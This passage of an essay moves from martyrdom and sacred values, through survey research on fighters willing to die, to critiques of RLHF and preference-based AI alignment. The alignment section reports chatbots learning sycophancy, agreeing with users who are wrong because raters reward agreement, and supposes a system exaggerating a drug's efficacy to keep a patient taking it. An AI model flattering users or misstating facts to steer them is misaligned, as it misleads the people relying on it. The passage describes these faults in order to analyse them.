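A lexicographic ranking can describe the same behaviour if we put "More does not swear" at the top and "More survives" below it. The two explanations predict different choices if swearing once would reduce the total number of times he swears. Suppose Henry's men had threatened to drug More and make him repeat the oath ten times unless he willingly swore it once. He should have sworn once if he wanted to minimise his oaths, but refused and let them drug him if he could not willingly swear. Nobody put More to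 this test, but his letters suggest that he would have refused, since he was worried about going against his conscience rather than about saying the words.

### A limit or a very strong desire

A defender of the preference account can object that "cannot" is an exaggeration. More's desire to avoid swearing was stronger than his desire to live, and an even stronger desire, such as to save his daughter from torture, might have changed his mind. The bishops who gave in had presumably also thought they could never swear.

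This is partly right. We can't tell from a refusal whether any reward would have been enough, and people are often wrong about what they could bring themselves to do. But a very strong desire and a volitional necessity would sometimes lead to different choices. Suppose someone had offered Perpetua a pill that would make her happy to sacrifice to the gods. If she had only had a strong aversion to sacrificing, she should have taken it and gone home with her son, just as a person with a strong fear of flying would gladly take a pill to get rid of the fear. It seems clear that she would have refused, because she would have seen taking it as another way of abandoning her faith.

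The objector can reply that the martyr also strongly wanted to keep her desire. Sen's meta-rankings allow for this description, and it is acceptable. But the preference account then includes a desire that she endorses, protects from change and doesn't weigh against her comfort, which is most of what Frankfurt meant by necessity. If the objector adds that the mother in Frankfurt's example must have wanted to keep her child more than she wanted the adoption, because she kept him, he is only inferring her ranking from her choice.

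### Fanatics

A terrorist may also feel that he cannot do otherwise, and endorse that feeling as wholeheartedly as Perpetua did. Bernholz's supreme values are found in totalitarian movements as well as in persecuted churches. G. A. Cohen raised this problem for Korsgaard with the example of a Mafioso whose sense of identity requires him to kill for his associates. She accepted that he has a kind of obligation, but argued, perhaps too optimistically, that he would give up this identity if he thought hard enough, because anyone who values anything must value humanity.

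Volitional necessity can explain why a person acts without settling whether the act is right. More, for example, supported burning heretics, and the authorities burned six people while he was Lord Chancellor. His conscience did not stop him from helping to make martyrs of people who also felt that they could not recant.

A conviction endangers more people when it gives someone a goal to impose on everyone else, such as "there must be no heretics", than when it limits only her own conduct, such as "I will not sacrifice". A limit is mainly dangerous to the person who holds it, but it can hurt others too. After Perpetua refused to sacrifice, Hilarianus had her father thrown down and beaten because he kept pleading with her, and her son grew up without her.

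### Why martyrs persuade

None of these explanations depends on a martyr's effect on other people, but that effect may explain why religions honour martyrs so highly. In *The evolution of costly displays, cooperation, and religion*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich points out that humans learn so much from one another that they can easily be misled by people who say things they don't believe. If a neighbour tells you that a blue mushroom is good to eat, you would be wise to see whether he eats it himself. Henrich argues that people evolved to look for acts that would be too great a sacrifice for someone who did not hold the belief, and to adopt beliefs accompanied by such acts. He later called these acts credibility-enhancing displays.

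Death is about as costly as a display can be. Suppose an onlooker thinks there is a 50% chance that a preacher is sincere, that one sincere preacher in five would die rather than recant, and that only one insincere preacher in a thousand would. If the preacher dies, the chance that he was sincere becomes

(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.001) ≈ 99.5%.

The onlooker has learned a lot about the preacher but nothing directly about God. A martyr can be sincere and still be wrong, so it is a mistake to take her death as proof that her belief is true, though perhaps this mistake usually did our ancestors little harm.

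In Henrich's model, a belief and a costly practice can sustain each other. Children who see adults make sacrifices for a belief come to hold it themselves, and make the same sacrifices when they grow up. Where nobody makes sacrifices, the belief dies out. Groups whose costly practices also promote cooperation may do better than other groups, which would help those practices spread. Not everyone in a group can be a martyr, but a few deaths may reach a large audience.

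Stark makes a similar argument about the 60s AD. He estimates that there were fewer than 3,000 Christians at the time, and Jesus had not returned as they expected. He thinks the deaths of James, Peter and Paul in that decade kept Christians from losing heart. This is plausible, but we can't know what would have happened if the three men had lived.

A martyr doesn't have to intend any of this. Thomas More tried to keep his opinions to himself, but Historic Royal Palaces describes the whole kingdom as waiting to see whether he would recant. Political movements also make use of their dead. After the war, the French Communist Party called itself the party of the 75,000 shot, although the Germans and their French allies had shot only a small fraction of that number in all of France. The school where Decour taught is now named after him.

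## Fighters ready to die for a group: what studies of sacred values and identity fusion found

Researchers can ask people who are still fighting what they would do if offered better terms, which nobody can ask Perpetua or Thomas More. Since the mid-2000s the anthropologist Scott Atran, the psychologists Jeremy Ginges and Ángel Gómez, and many colleagues have surveyed militants, soldiers and civilians in places such as the West Bank, Morocco and northern Iraq. Some were defending their homes, and others supported attacks on civilians. Because people can be equally ready to die for a good cause or a terrible one, the researchers ask them all much the same questions.

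Atran, Sheikh and Gómez (2014), in *For Cause and Comrade*, argued that people willingly fight and die when they are unconditionally committed both to a sacred cause and to their comrades. They call such people devoted actors. The hypothesis combines two ideas:

- Sacred values, which people refuse to trade for material benefits, need not be religious. Atran, in *Sacred Values*, counts human rights as an example.
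- Identity fusion is a felt oneness with a group, person or value in which the personal self stays active.

According to the hypothesis, each makes people more willing to sacrifice, and the two together have more effect than the sum of their separate effects. We can write a person's willingness as

W = a + bF + cS + dFS,

where F is 1 if she is fused with the group and 0 if she isn't, and S is 1 if she holds the value sacred and 0 if she doesn't. The hypothesis is that d is greater than zero. Suppose a, b and c are each 1 and d is 2. Someone with neither trait scores 1, someone with only one of them scores 2, and a devoted actor scores 5. If d were zero, she would score 3.

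### Measuring devotion

Researchers usually test whether a value is sacred by asking people whether they would give it up for any benefit, however large. Refusing a hypothetical offer requires no sacrifice, so Atran's team has sometimes offered real money. *What Sustains Wars* (Atran, 2025), a review of research on the will to fight, describes a test in which people could earn money by anonymously writing "I don't believe in God" on a piece of paper and then burning it. Anyone who refuses gives up money to avoid an act that would leave no trace.

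The simplest measure of fusion is a set of five pictures. Each shows a small circle for the self and a large one for the group. In the first picture the circles are separate, and in the last the small one is entirely inside the large one. People who choose the last picture count as fused. In questionnaires, people instead rate how much they agree with statements such as "I am one with my country" and "I make my country strong". The psychologist William Swann, who helped develop the idea, explains the second statement in the Association for Psychological Science's *People With “Fused” Identities Are Willing to Die for Their Social Group* by saying that fused people feel they give the group strength and get strength from it. In earlier research using the pictures, about 40% of Spaniards were fused with their country, compared with 20% of Americans.

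### Offering money for holy land

*Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) tested how people respond to offers for something they hold sacred. The researchers surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom supported Hamas or Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed the compromises they were asked about, and some also said their people should never accept one, however great the benefit. The researchers called this second group moral absolutists. It included 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and around 80% of the refugees.

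Each participant responded to one of three randomly assigned versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In one deal shown to settlers, Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank, and there would be two states. The sweetened version added a billion dollars a year from the United States to Israel for a hundred years. In the symbolic version, the Palestinians would instead give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to many of them.

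The sweetened deals made participants who weren't absolutists less angry and less inclined to support violence against the deal, as an economist would expect. Among the absolutists, the sweetened deals increased anger and support for violence. In some experiments the sweetener was a life free of war and terrorism instead of money, and it had the same effect.

This is a problem for a simple preference model. Suppose a settler ranks outcomes by how much land and how much money her people have. She may hate giving up the land, but she should hate it slightly less if a billion dollars a year comes with it, even if land has absolute priority for her. Under such a lexicographic ranking, she would still prefer more money when the amount of land is the same.

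A preference theorist can reply that giving up land and selling it are different outcomes. Someone might happily let a neighbour cut across her garden but take offence if he offered her five dollars for it. Dividing up outcomes like this can be too convenient, as with Sen's apples, but the symbolic deals provide some independent evidence for it. They offered nothing material, and participants did not think them more likely to succeed, yet they calmed the absolutists. When Israel also made a symbolic concession, the odds that a refugee would feel joy at news of a suicide attack fell by about half. A 50% chance, for example, would have fallen to about 34%. So the absolutists seem to have cared about what accepting a deal would mean, which a ranking by land and money leaves out.

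The results favour the commitment account over that simple ranking, since a commitment can rule out certain reasons for giving way as well as certain acts. Ginges and Atran describe such people as acting on "principles rather than prospects". But the study measured anger and support for violence, and nobody had to choose between the basic deal and the sweetened one. A settler could find the sweetened deal more insulting and still take it if she had to accept one. The absolutists may also have been bargaining, using the survey to tell politicians not to try buying them off, although this doesn't explain why the other participants softened.

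People also make some trade-offs with sacred values. Ginges and colleagues accept that people can give up one sacred value for another. In earlier laboratory studies, mostly of American students, people who called a value absolute often found ways to compromise when the stakes were high enough. The students may have cared less about their values than the settlers and refugees did, or the benefits in the peace deals may have been too small.

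### Jumping in front of a trolley

Swann (2010), in *Dying and killing*, reports that his team asked 62 Spanish students online whether they would jump off a bridge into the path of a runaway trolley if that were the only way to save five other Spaniards. Of the 24 students who were fused with Spain, 75% said they would jump, compared with 24% of the 38 who weren't. The strength of students' ordinary identification with Spain, measured by a standard questionnaire, made no significant difference.

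In a second study, 207 students could save five Europeans either by jumping or by diverting the trolley so that it killed one Spaniard. Among the fused students, 63% chose to jump, 5% to divert the trolley and 32% to let the Europeans die. Most of the non-fused students let them die. A third study put five Europeans on one track and five Americans on another, and participants could save only one group. The reported statistics imply that 22 of the 25 fused participants would have died for the Europeans, while 37 of the 41 non-fused participants would have done nothing. Dislike of Americans did not explain the results.

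In the fourth study, 171 participants imagined that it was 11 March 2004, the day terrorists bombed trains in Madrid. In the scenario, a fellow Spaniard was about to jump to his death, which would set off events that killed five terrorists. Fused participants favoured pushing him aside and jumping themselves.

Swann's team meant this choice to make no practical difference, since the same terrorists die and Spain loses one person either way. If so, fused people care about who makes the sacrifice as well as what it achieves, just as Sen's boy A cared about who chose the small apple. But pushing the man aside also saves his life, so a person who cared about him enough would do it without being fused with any group. A better test would have made it impossible to save him, for example by having him die of an illness the same afternoon.

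### Whether a fused person sacrifices herself

Martel, Buhrmester and colleagues (2021), in *Why True Believers Make the Ultimate Sacrifice*, write that fusion makes defending a group or cause "equivalent to defending the self". If that were literally true, a fused Spaniard who jumped would be protecting herself, and egoism could explain her act after all.

The trolley studies make this reading unlikely. Spain would survive the loss of five people, so a woman who thought of Spain's survival as her own should stay on the bridge, because then both she and Spain would live. Swann also holds that fused people keep a strong personal self and direct its efforts towards the group. Even if the woman feels one with Spain, she loses the decades she would otherwise have lived if she jumps.

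She might not see it as a loss, though. If she believed that she would live on in her country, she would be like the martyr who is certain of paradise. Agreeing that "I am one with my country" doesn't show whether she believes this or only feels strongly attached.

In seven more studies, Swann and his colleagues (2014) examined what people think and feel as they decide whether to sacrifice themselves for their group. Strongly fused people reacted emotionally to the danger facing other members, and this emotion led them to choose sacrifice. Weakly fused people's first impulse was to save themselves. We would need a test like Batson's, which gives people an easy way to leave, to tell whether fused people wanted relief from this emotion or cared about the other members for those members' own sake.

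### Comrades or cause

In 2011 civilians in the Libyan city of Misrata formed battalions to fight Muammar Gaddafi's forces. Whitehouse, McQuinn and colleagues (2014), in *Brothers in arms*, studied members of these battalions to find out why people will die for others they aren't related to. According to the University of Oxford's *Study finds brothers in arms ‘bond like family’* (2014), the researchers surveyed 179 people from four battalions, some of whom had fought on the front line while others drove ambulances or repaired vehicles. Among the frontline fighters, 99% were fused with their families and 97% with their own battalions. When they had to choose the stronger bond, 45% chose the battalion, compared with 28% of those who didn't fight.

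Only 1% of battalion members were fused with ordinary Libyans who supported the revolution but hadn't joined a battalion, so they seem to have been more attached to the people beside them than to Libyans in general. In Pacific Standard's *Violent Extremism Isn't Really Motivated by Religion*, a researcher who went to Libya to study the rebels says that fighters generally risk their lives for each other rather than for abstract values such as "king and country". On that view, Monsoor's love for his teammates would matter more than any commitment to his country or unit.

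Research in Iraq suggests that some fighters put the cause first. Gómez and Atran (2017), in *The devoted actor's will to fight*, report a study of 56 people who had fought the Islamic State (ISIS) at the village of Kudilah. Many veterans called the battle the fiercest of their lives. The 56 were 19 Peshmerga (soldiers of the Kurdish regional government), 17 Kurds in the Iraqi army and 20 members of a Sunni Arab militia. More than half of them had been wounded in battle.

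The researchers asked each fighter to choose between his most important values, such as an independent Kurdistan, and the groups he was fused with. At least once, 86% chose a value over a group, and 59% chose a value over their own family. Fighters who did so were more willing to make costly sacrifices for the value. In a similar online study of 545 people in Spain, more than 77% chose family.

The Libyan and Iraqi results don't directly contradict each other, because the Libyans chose between two groups, whereas the Iraqis chose between groups and values. The Libyan rebels might also have put freedom above their battalions if asked. In his 2025 review, Atran accepts that some fighters are devoted mainly to a small band of comrades and others to a larger cause.

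The Spanish studies also suggest that people can put a value first without giving it absolute priority. In a follow-up with 280 people, those who chose a value over their family found the choice extremely difficult, much like someone who has made two promises and can keep only one. If they had a lexicographic ranking with the value at the top, the choice should have been easy, because their families would have mattered only as a tie-breaker.

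The Iraqi fighters' scores for willingness to make sacrifices were surprisingly low. On a scale from 0 to 5, the averages were 2.56 for the Peshmerga, 1.82 for the Iraqi army Kurds and 1.70 for the militia. The questions may be one reason. Atran says his team's questions for frontline fighters have included whether they would carry out a suicide attack, kill civilians, or torture women and children. A soldier who would die to defend his village but would never torture anyone gets a low score. So the scale combines a fighter's willingness to sacrifice himself for his cause with his willingness to harm other people for it.

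### Spiritual strength and the chance of winning

Atran's team also asked fighters to compare the physical strength of different armies by resizing bodies on a tablet. Fighters from ISIS and from the PKK, a secular Kurdish militant group, threw down the tablets and said that only spiritual strength mattered, meaning bravery and belief in what they were fighting for. The researchers then measured spiritual strength too. Among the fighters surveyed in 2016, the correlation between ratings of spiritual strength and willingness to make sacrifices was 0.32, so one accounts for about 10% of the variation in the other.

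Gómez and Atran treat such results as evidence against the idea that fighters weigh gains and losses. But in one of their online studies, 1,164 people judged spiritual strength more important than physical strength for winning a battle. A fighter who agrees may still be weighing gains and losses. He may think his side has more courage, expect courage to win, and conclude that his sacrifice is likely to achieve something.

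In the 2025 review, Atran argues that governments repeatedly misjudge wars because they count weapons and ignore the will to fight. American officials overestimated the Iraqi army in 2014 and underestimated Ukraine in 2022. He also discusses Britain's refusal to negotiate with Germany in 1940, when Britain's military prospects were bleak. He may be right, but it is easy to find a strong will in a country after it has held out, so the surveys are more useful if researchers do them before the fighting starts.

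### Whether the two ingredients need each other

*Devoted actors* (Atran, Sheikh and Gómez, 2014) describes a survey of Moroccans in communities with links to militant jihad. Only those who were fused with a family-like group and also held Islamic law sacred were more willing than unwilling to make serious sacrifices. In three other places covered in Atran's review, people who met both conditions were also the most willing.

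| Survey | Sacred value | Fused with | Share with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moroccan neighbourhoods | Islamic law | A family-like group of comrades | About a third |
| Gaza, 2025 | Islamic law | Palestine | About a fifth |
| Spain, 2014 | Democracy | Spain | 12% |
| Taiwan, 2025 (soldiers in reserve, first responders and others) | Democracy | Taiwan | 49% |

The Spaniards showed the effect only after researchers reminded them of terrorism, and even then the devoted actors among them were more unwilling than willing to make sacrifices. The Iraqi study could not test whether fusion and sacred values strengthen each other, because all 56 fighters had both.

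Martel and colleagues compared fusion and sacred values with a third possible influence, moral conviction, which is the sense that a position follows from one's own deepest beliefs about right and wrong. They ran six online studies, five with Americans and one with Spaniards, which included 1,272 people after exclusions. The studies covered people on both sides of the gun control and abortion debates. Participants said how far they agreed with statements such as "I would sacrifice my life if it advanced my position on gun control".

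When the researchers considered all three influences together, fusion with the cause was the strongest predictor in every study, though in one it fell just short of statistical significance. Sacred values and moral conviction each improved the prediction in only one study. The influences did not strengthen one another in any of the six studies, so there was no sign that d was greater than zero. Gómez, who helped develop the devoted actor hypothesis, was one of the researchers.

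One explanation is that these participants weren't in a violent conflict with another group, where sacred values may matter more. Martel and colleagues also point out that the questions about sacred values concern refusing to sell out, while those about fusion concern positive feelings. This difference matters for the commitment account. Thomas More's conscience ruled out swearing an oath but gave him no reason to take up arms against the king. If a sacred value limits what a person will do, we shouldn't expect it alone to predict that she will fight.

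Some later studies by Atran's team measure fusion with a value instead of directly measuring whether the value is sacred. This makes the hypothesis harder to test, because fusion with a group and fusion with a value are measures of the same kind of feeling. A person inclined to choose the most extreme picture for one may well choose it for the other.

### Bonds that fade

Whitehouse and his colleagues think that suffering together may have bonded the Libyan fighters. The University of Oxford notes another possibility, that people who bond easily with their battalion are more likely to end up on the front line. If shared suffering does bond fighters, we also need to know how long the bond lasts.

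Bautista, Fregenal and colleagues (2025), in *Shared dysphoric experiences activate identity fusion, but not forever*, compared surveys of 22,826 Spaniards from 2017 to 2022. On a scale from 0 to 6, average fusion with Spain was 2.31 in 2019, rose to 2.72 in 2020 during the COVID-19 pandemic, and fell to 2.43 in 2021 and 2.21 in 2022. In an experiment, reminding people of the pandemic also increased fusion. In Ukraine, fusion with both the country and democracy was higher one month after the war began than one month before it, but had dropped again eight months later.

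If a fighter's bond with the group strengthens and weakens with events, it is less like a standing commitment than it first appears. A volunteer who would die for her country in the first month of a war might no longer be willing to by winter. On Heathwood's theory of welfare, this means she loses more by dying in the first month, because most of the desires she would have had later would be about other things.

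But the changes in Spain were small. The year of the survey accounted for less than 1% of the variation in fusion, and each survey used a different sample, so the averages could have changed even if strongly fused people had not. Atran reports a study in 35 Spanish prisons in which convicted jihadists said they were as fused with their group as when they were sentenced, nearly five years earlier on average, while members of violent Latino gangs said their bonds had weakened. The prisoners had to remember how they used to feel, and a jihadist may not want to admit that he has wavered. Still, the difference between the groups suggests that some bonds last much longer than others.

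### From saying to doing

In Swann's first trolley study, 27 of 62 students (44%) said they would die to save five strangers. It is hard to believe that nearly half would really have jumped. Even Batson's more empathic participants tended to leave once the shocks were clearly painful. Martel and colleagues say their surveys can't show whether people who endorse dying for a cause would do it.

Among the fighters at Kudilah, those who had been wounded were more willing to make further sacrifices, which connects what they said to what they had done. But a wound depends partly on luck, and being wounded might itself have strengthened their commitment. The Libyan study is better evidence. Its frontline fighters had chosen a more dangerous job than those who drove ambulances or repaired trucks, and they were more likely to put their battalion first. But the researchers surveyed them after they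 had made that choice.

*Engaging in extreme activism in support of others' political struggles* came close to studying people while they were deciding whether to fight. The study recruited 83 people, mostly from Western countries, who had publicly asked how to volunteer for the YPG, a Kurdish militia fighting ISIS. Only eight of them (9.6%) had joined. Some of the others may have gone later, but the figure shows that many people can express interest in fighting without having done it. A survey of fighters also leaves out those who have already died, the people it is most important for the theory to explain.

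### Suicide attackers who may have wanted to die

So far we have assumed that people who give their lives for a cause would otherwise have wanted to live, but some researchers doubt this about suicide attackers. In 2010, the Israeli psychologist Ariel Merari and his colleagues published assessments of 15 Palestinians imprisoned after setting out to carry out suicide attacks. They found suicidal tendencies in six and signs of depression in eight, but no suicidal tendencies in a comparison group of prisoners who had taken part in other political violence.

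The criminologist Adam Lankford went further in *The Myth of Martyrdom* (2013). He argued that many suicide attackers want to escape their own lives, and that an attack lets them die without disgrace in communities that condemn suicide but honour martyrs.

Merari's comparison group makes it unlikely that prison alone had depressed the would-be attackers. But he studied only 15 of them, nine of whom showed no suicidal tendencies, and those who fail or get caught may have been more troubled than those who succeed. Lankford relies heavily on life stories pieced together afterwards, in which a bereavement or a failed exam can look like the cause, although most people who suffer such things never attack anyone. The sociologists Robert Brym and Bader Araj interviewed relatives and friends of Palestinian suicide bombers and found little sign of depression, but relatives may deny it because they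 prefer to remember the bomber as a martyr.

The hedonic account fits a suicidal attacker better than it fits Perpetua or Monsoor, because the attacker may be seeking relief from misery. His death was not a self-sacrifice if the rest of his life would have been worse than death. But if his depression would have lifted, he lost years he would have been glad to have, perhaps without knowing it.

A person can also both want to die and be devoted to a cause. Despair might explain why he was willing to die, and devotion why he chose this way of doing it. One way to separate the motives would be to ask whether he would accept an equally useful mission that he would probably survive. If he cared only about the cause, he would have no reason to insist on the deadlier mission. If he refused any mission he might return from, death was probably part of what he wanted.

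Most people who risk death in war don't choose a mission certain to kill them. More than half of the roughly 90 ISIS fighters at Kudilah died, including more than a dozen suicide attackers. A wish to die may have motivated some of the suicide attackers, but it is a less likely explanation for the others, who kept fighting several hundred opponents while they still had some chance of surviving.

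## AI trained on human preferences: what the data leave out of human values

Engineers who build chatbots mostly rely on simpler evidence than what fighters say about themselves in surveys. They collect people's choices between two answers, turn these choices into scores, and train the chatbot to score well, hoping it will then behave in ways people value. This method puts the preference account into practice.

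A language model, the program behind a chatbot, first learns to predict how text will continue. That alone doesn't make it helpful or honest, so developers train it further. In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) describe reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as the dominant technique for this.

### From choices to scores

In RLHF, human raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Engineers use these choices to train a second program, the reward model, which gives each answer a score. They then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

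A formula called the Bradley-Terry model connects the scores to the choices. The probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d)),

where d is A's score minus B's and e is about 2.718. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, then d is 1 and P is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. To fit the reward model, engineers start from the choices and adjust the scores until the formula makes those choices as probable as possible. If 73 of 100 raters pick A, the best-fitting difference is about 1, and if 90 do, it is about 2.2. The reward model works from the text of an answer, so it can also score answers that nobody has rated.

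These scores don't measure pleasure, even though engineers call them rewards. Only the differences between them matter, so 102 and 101 would work as well as 2 and 1. How often people choose A determines the size of the difference, much as the soldier's choices between gambles determined the differences between her utilities. But a 73–27 split could mean that every rater slightly favours A and sometimes picks B, or that 73 raters firmly favour A and 27 firmly favour B. Kazeev and Phan point out that standard RLHF largely treats disagreement as noise and averages it away.

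The formula also assumes that people choose what they prefer with a fixed reliability. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses a more general rule in which a number β represents this reliability. With two options, the rule replaces d with β × d. At β = 0 people choose at random, and at high values of β they almost always choose what they prefer. A score difference of 1 with β = 1 predicts the same choices as a difference of 0.5 with β = 2. The predictions also stay the same if we reverse the sign of every score and change β from 1 to −1, which would mean that people try to pick what they like least. Nobody believes this, but the choices alone can't rule it out, so engineers have to assume it is false.

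### The same choice for different reasons

Suppose a man asks a chatbot what is wrong with his short story. Answer A explains the story's flaws, and answer B falsely tells him it is perfect. Two raters, Ana and Ben, both pick A. Ana picks it because she enjoys blunt criticism. Ben would rather read the praise, but he has promised himself never to reward a falsehood. Both choices are recorded as "A over B", which leaves out that Ana chose from inclination and Ben from commitment.

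Ana might pick a blunt answer that invents a flaw over a gentle one that is accurate, but Ben would pick the gentle one. A reward model trained only on the earlier choice has no basis for predicting this difference, just as we couldn't tell the two farmers apart by the ranking they shared.

A defender of preferences can reply that engineers should collect the second comparison too, and that would work for Ana and Ben. But *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that there are infinitely many possible comparisons, so someone has to choose which ones to ask about. We might find out whether a person values integrity by asking whether she would keep a promise under pressure, but we would think of that question only if we already had some idea of what integrity is.

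Some choices don't express the chooser's values. Edelman and colleagues note that a person who puts her career before her relationships may be ambitious or may be giving in to social pressure. In a 2025 workshop draft, *Aligning AI with Human Values*, the philosopher Ruth Chang describes a similar problem with a company's choices. She reports that Amazon developed a program to find the best job candidates by looking for people like those it had hired before. Most of those hires were men, so the program marked down applicants who mentioned, for example, being captain of a women's chess club. The program treated past hiring as a revealed preference and learned a bias that Amazon didn't want.

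Raters may also choose against values they hold. Kazeev and Phan report that people say they want honest and accurate answers but reward agreement more consistently than correction. Chatbots trained on their approval therefore learn to agree with users who are wrong, a fault known as sycophancy. Even if people do prefer flattery, as a preference theorist could say, many of them presumably wish they didn't, like a smoker who wishes she didn't enjoy smoking. A choice between two answers records the preference but not the wish to be rid of it.

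### Values that don't fit on one scale

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call "preference" a thin concept, because it means only that one option is better than another in some sense. Someone may like the option more, tend to choose it, or judge it better all things considered. Concepts such as honesty, health and beauty are thick, because they also describe what is good about the option. Applying them can take a lot of knowledge. To judge whether an action is helpful, for example, we have to work out what the person being helped is trying to do.

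This criticism is weaker when the reward model is built from a language model, which has learned a lot about how people use words like "honest". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that language models may capture much of the meaning of such words, but doubt that the models can use them to reason reliably in unfamiliar cases.

Promises cause a more technical problem. In reinforcement learning, engineers usually add up rewards from moment to moment, and each reward depends only on the current situation and action. If the description of the farmer's situation covers only her crops and the water level, taking extra water earns the same reward even if she promised not to. Engineers can add the promise to the description, but only if they realise it matters.

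The other main criticism is that some values can't be ranked against each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who can stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty, or emigrate to a country where she would be financially secure but have no political freedom. She may think neither option is better, but also not think they are equally good. If she did think they were equally good, the offer of a slightly higher salary in the new country should make her prefer to emigrate, but it may not.

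No set of scores can represent this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that many people in her position choose at random between staying and leaving, whether or not leaving comes with the raise, but 95% choose leaving with the raise over leaving without it. The even splits imply that all three options have the same score, but the 95% implies that the scores of the two leaving options differ by about 2.9. If engineers have the same number of choices of each kind, the best-fitting scores are a compromise that predicts the wrong percentages for all three comparisons.

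| Options | What people choose | What the scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| Leave with the raise, or leave without it | 95% take the raise | 79% |
| Leave with the raise, or stay | 50% leave | 66% |
| Leave without the raise, or stay | 50% leave | 34% |

There is some evidence that people make choices that standard models of rational preference can't explain. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, cites experiments by Cettolin and Riedl in which about half the participants did so. But many everyday tasks don't raise this problem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a single score is reasonable for buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are willing to trade quality against cost or time against comfort.

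### How researchers use the word "values"

Researchers in AI alignment try to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) studied what these researchers mean by this. They started from four highly cited papers on training AI systems with human feedback and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They sorted the 576 by number of citations, discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Two members of the team read each paper and recorded, among other things, whether it defined values and whether it treated them as preferences or principles.

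Of the papers reviewed, 79% neither defined nor described values, and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. Only 9% based values on principles, and 91% didn't specify whose values they meant.

The readers often disagreed. Smart and colleagues report average agreement of around 85%, but their figures for individual questions average about 70%. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the readers scored 0.22 on whether a paper defined values and 0.47 on whether it treated values as preferences or principles, so the 79% is less reliable than the 82%.

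Another weakness of the 82% figure is that all four starting papers are about training on human feedback, so the papers that cite them are especially likely to use preferences. The survey is therefore better evidence about this branch of the field than about everyone who works on AI and values. A paper that doesn't define values may also be claiming less than its critics suppose. For example, one of the four starting papers says that its method matched the preferences of a specific group, mostly its raters and researchers, and not human values more broadly.

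Smart and colleagues also noticed that some researchers replace human raters with language models, partly because people are slow and expensive. Li describes developers training systems on preferences generated by language models. In a method called constitutional AI, a model compares answers using a short list of written principles. Such a list can mention honesty directly, but someone still has to interpret it. Edelman and colleagues imagine a student asking for the answers to a take-home exam. A system told to be helpful could provide them, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers.

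### Asking people what they attend to

One proposed replacement starts by asking people about their reasons. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, define values as the criteria people use in choosing, excluding those that are merely instrumental. For example, someone choosing a restaurant where she can reconnect with an old friend wants one that is open and quiet enough for an intimate talk. Intimacy counts as a value because it is part of what she cares about, while the restaurant being open is only a means to having dinner there.

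In their method, a chatbot interviews people about what they pay attention to when they make a difficult choice and turns the answers into short descriptions of their values. Other participants then judge which of two values is wiser in a given situation. The method should distinguish Ana, who pays attention to how direct an answer is, from Ben, who pays attention to whether it is true.

Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method with 500 Americans, using three deliberately divisive requests for advice, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. About 89% felt well represented, and 89% thought the result was fair. This is encouraging, since people on opposite sides of the abortion debate rarely agree that a process was fair. But feeling well represented doesn't show the descriptions were accurate, because people may accept whatever wording the chatbot suggests. The researchers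 also left training a model on the results to later work.

The method may miss some commitments as well. Many of the Carnegie medallists didn't describe weighing anything before they acted. Someone with a firm commitment may never consider breaking it, so she may not mention it when a chatbot asks what she paid attention to.

Edelman and colleagues (2025) group this method with others under the name "thick models of value". These models restrict what can count as a value, in one or more of four ways:

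- A value must have a certain subject or form, for example by being part of living well and not just a means to it.
- It must have a connection to real life, as when a community accepts a norm and acts on it.
- It must pass a basic test of usefulness, as honesty does by remaining helpful in many different situations.
- It must improve on an earlier value, for example by correcting something that value overlooked.

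The last restriction would let a system treat some changes in people's values as progress and others as decline, which a list of preferences doesn't allow. Edelman and colleagues admit that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

### Roles and hard choices

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose training an AI system to meet the standards of a social role, such as being a good assistant, with the people it affects agreeing on those standards. This resembles the commitment account, since a role gives people reasons that don't depend on their mood. A good nurse gives patients their medicine on time whether or not she feels like it. Roles also differ in ways that averaging would hide. Li suggests that nurses may focus on caring for the whole patient and doctors on accurate diagnosis, although both follow the same basic principles of medical ethics.

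Kazeev and Phan object that people with bad values could agree on bad standards. They would instead have every system pursue competence within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. These are limits on conduct, like the one Thomas More observed when he refused to swear an oath, and not goals to trade against others. The limit of honesty would stop a system from exaggerating how well a drug works to keep a patient taking it, as a system that pursued only results might. But they allow some compromise over how strictly to apply the limits, so their system could help write a persuasive sales pitch but could not invent a customer's testimonial.

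Chang proposes that in choices like the one between staying and emigrating, the options can be "on a par", meaning they are comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equally good. More information may not help. A person can know exactly how two teas taste to her, find neither tastier, and still find neither tastier after one improves slightly.

When options are on a par, Chang thinks a person can commit to one, which can make it the better option for her, or drift into one without standing behind it. Suppose a hiring program rates Arun as more productive than Bing, but Bing as more creative in a team. If the two are on a par, the program should refer the choice to the hiring committee. If the committee commits to productivity, the program gives productivity just enough extra weight to put Arun ahead, and uses the new weight for later candidates. If the committee only drifts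 into hiring Arun, the weights stay the same.

The committee hires Arun whether it commits to him or drifts into the choice, so the program has to find out which happened. For Chang, even a perfect prediction of what the committee would commit to is not enough, because the extra value comes from actually committing. Her proposal separates commitment from choice more clearly than the others do. But in practice the program would have to rely on what the committee reports, and its members may not know whether they committed or drifted. Chang's commitments also settle choices in which neither option is better, whereas Perpetua didn't regard her faith and her freedom as on a par.

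### Satisfying people by changing them

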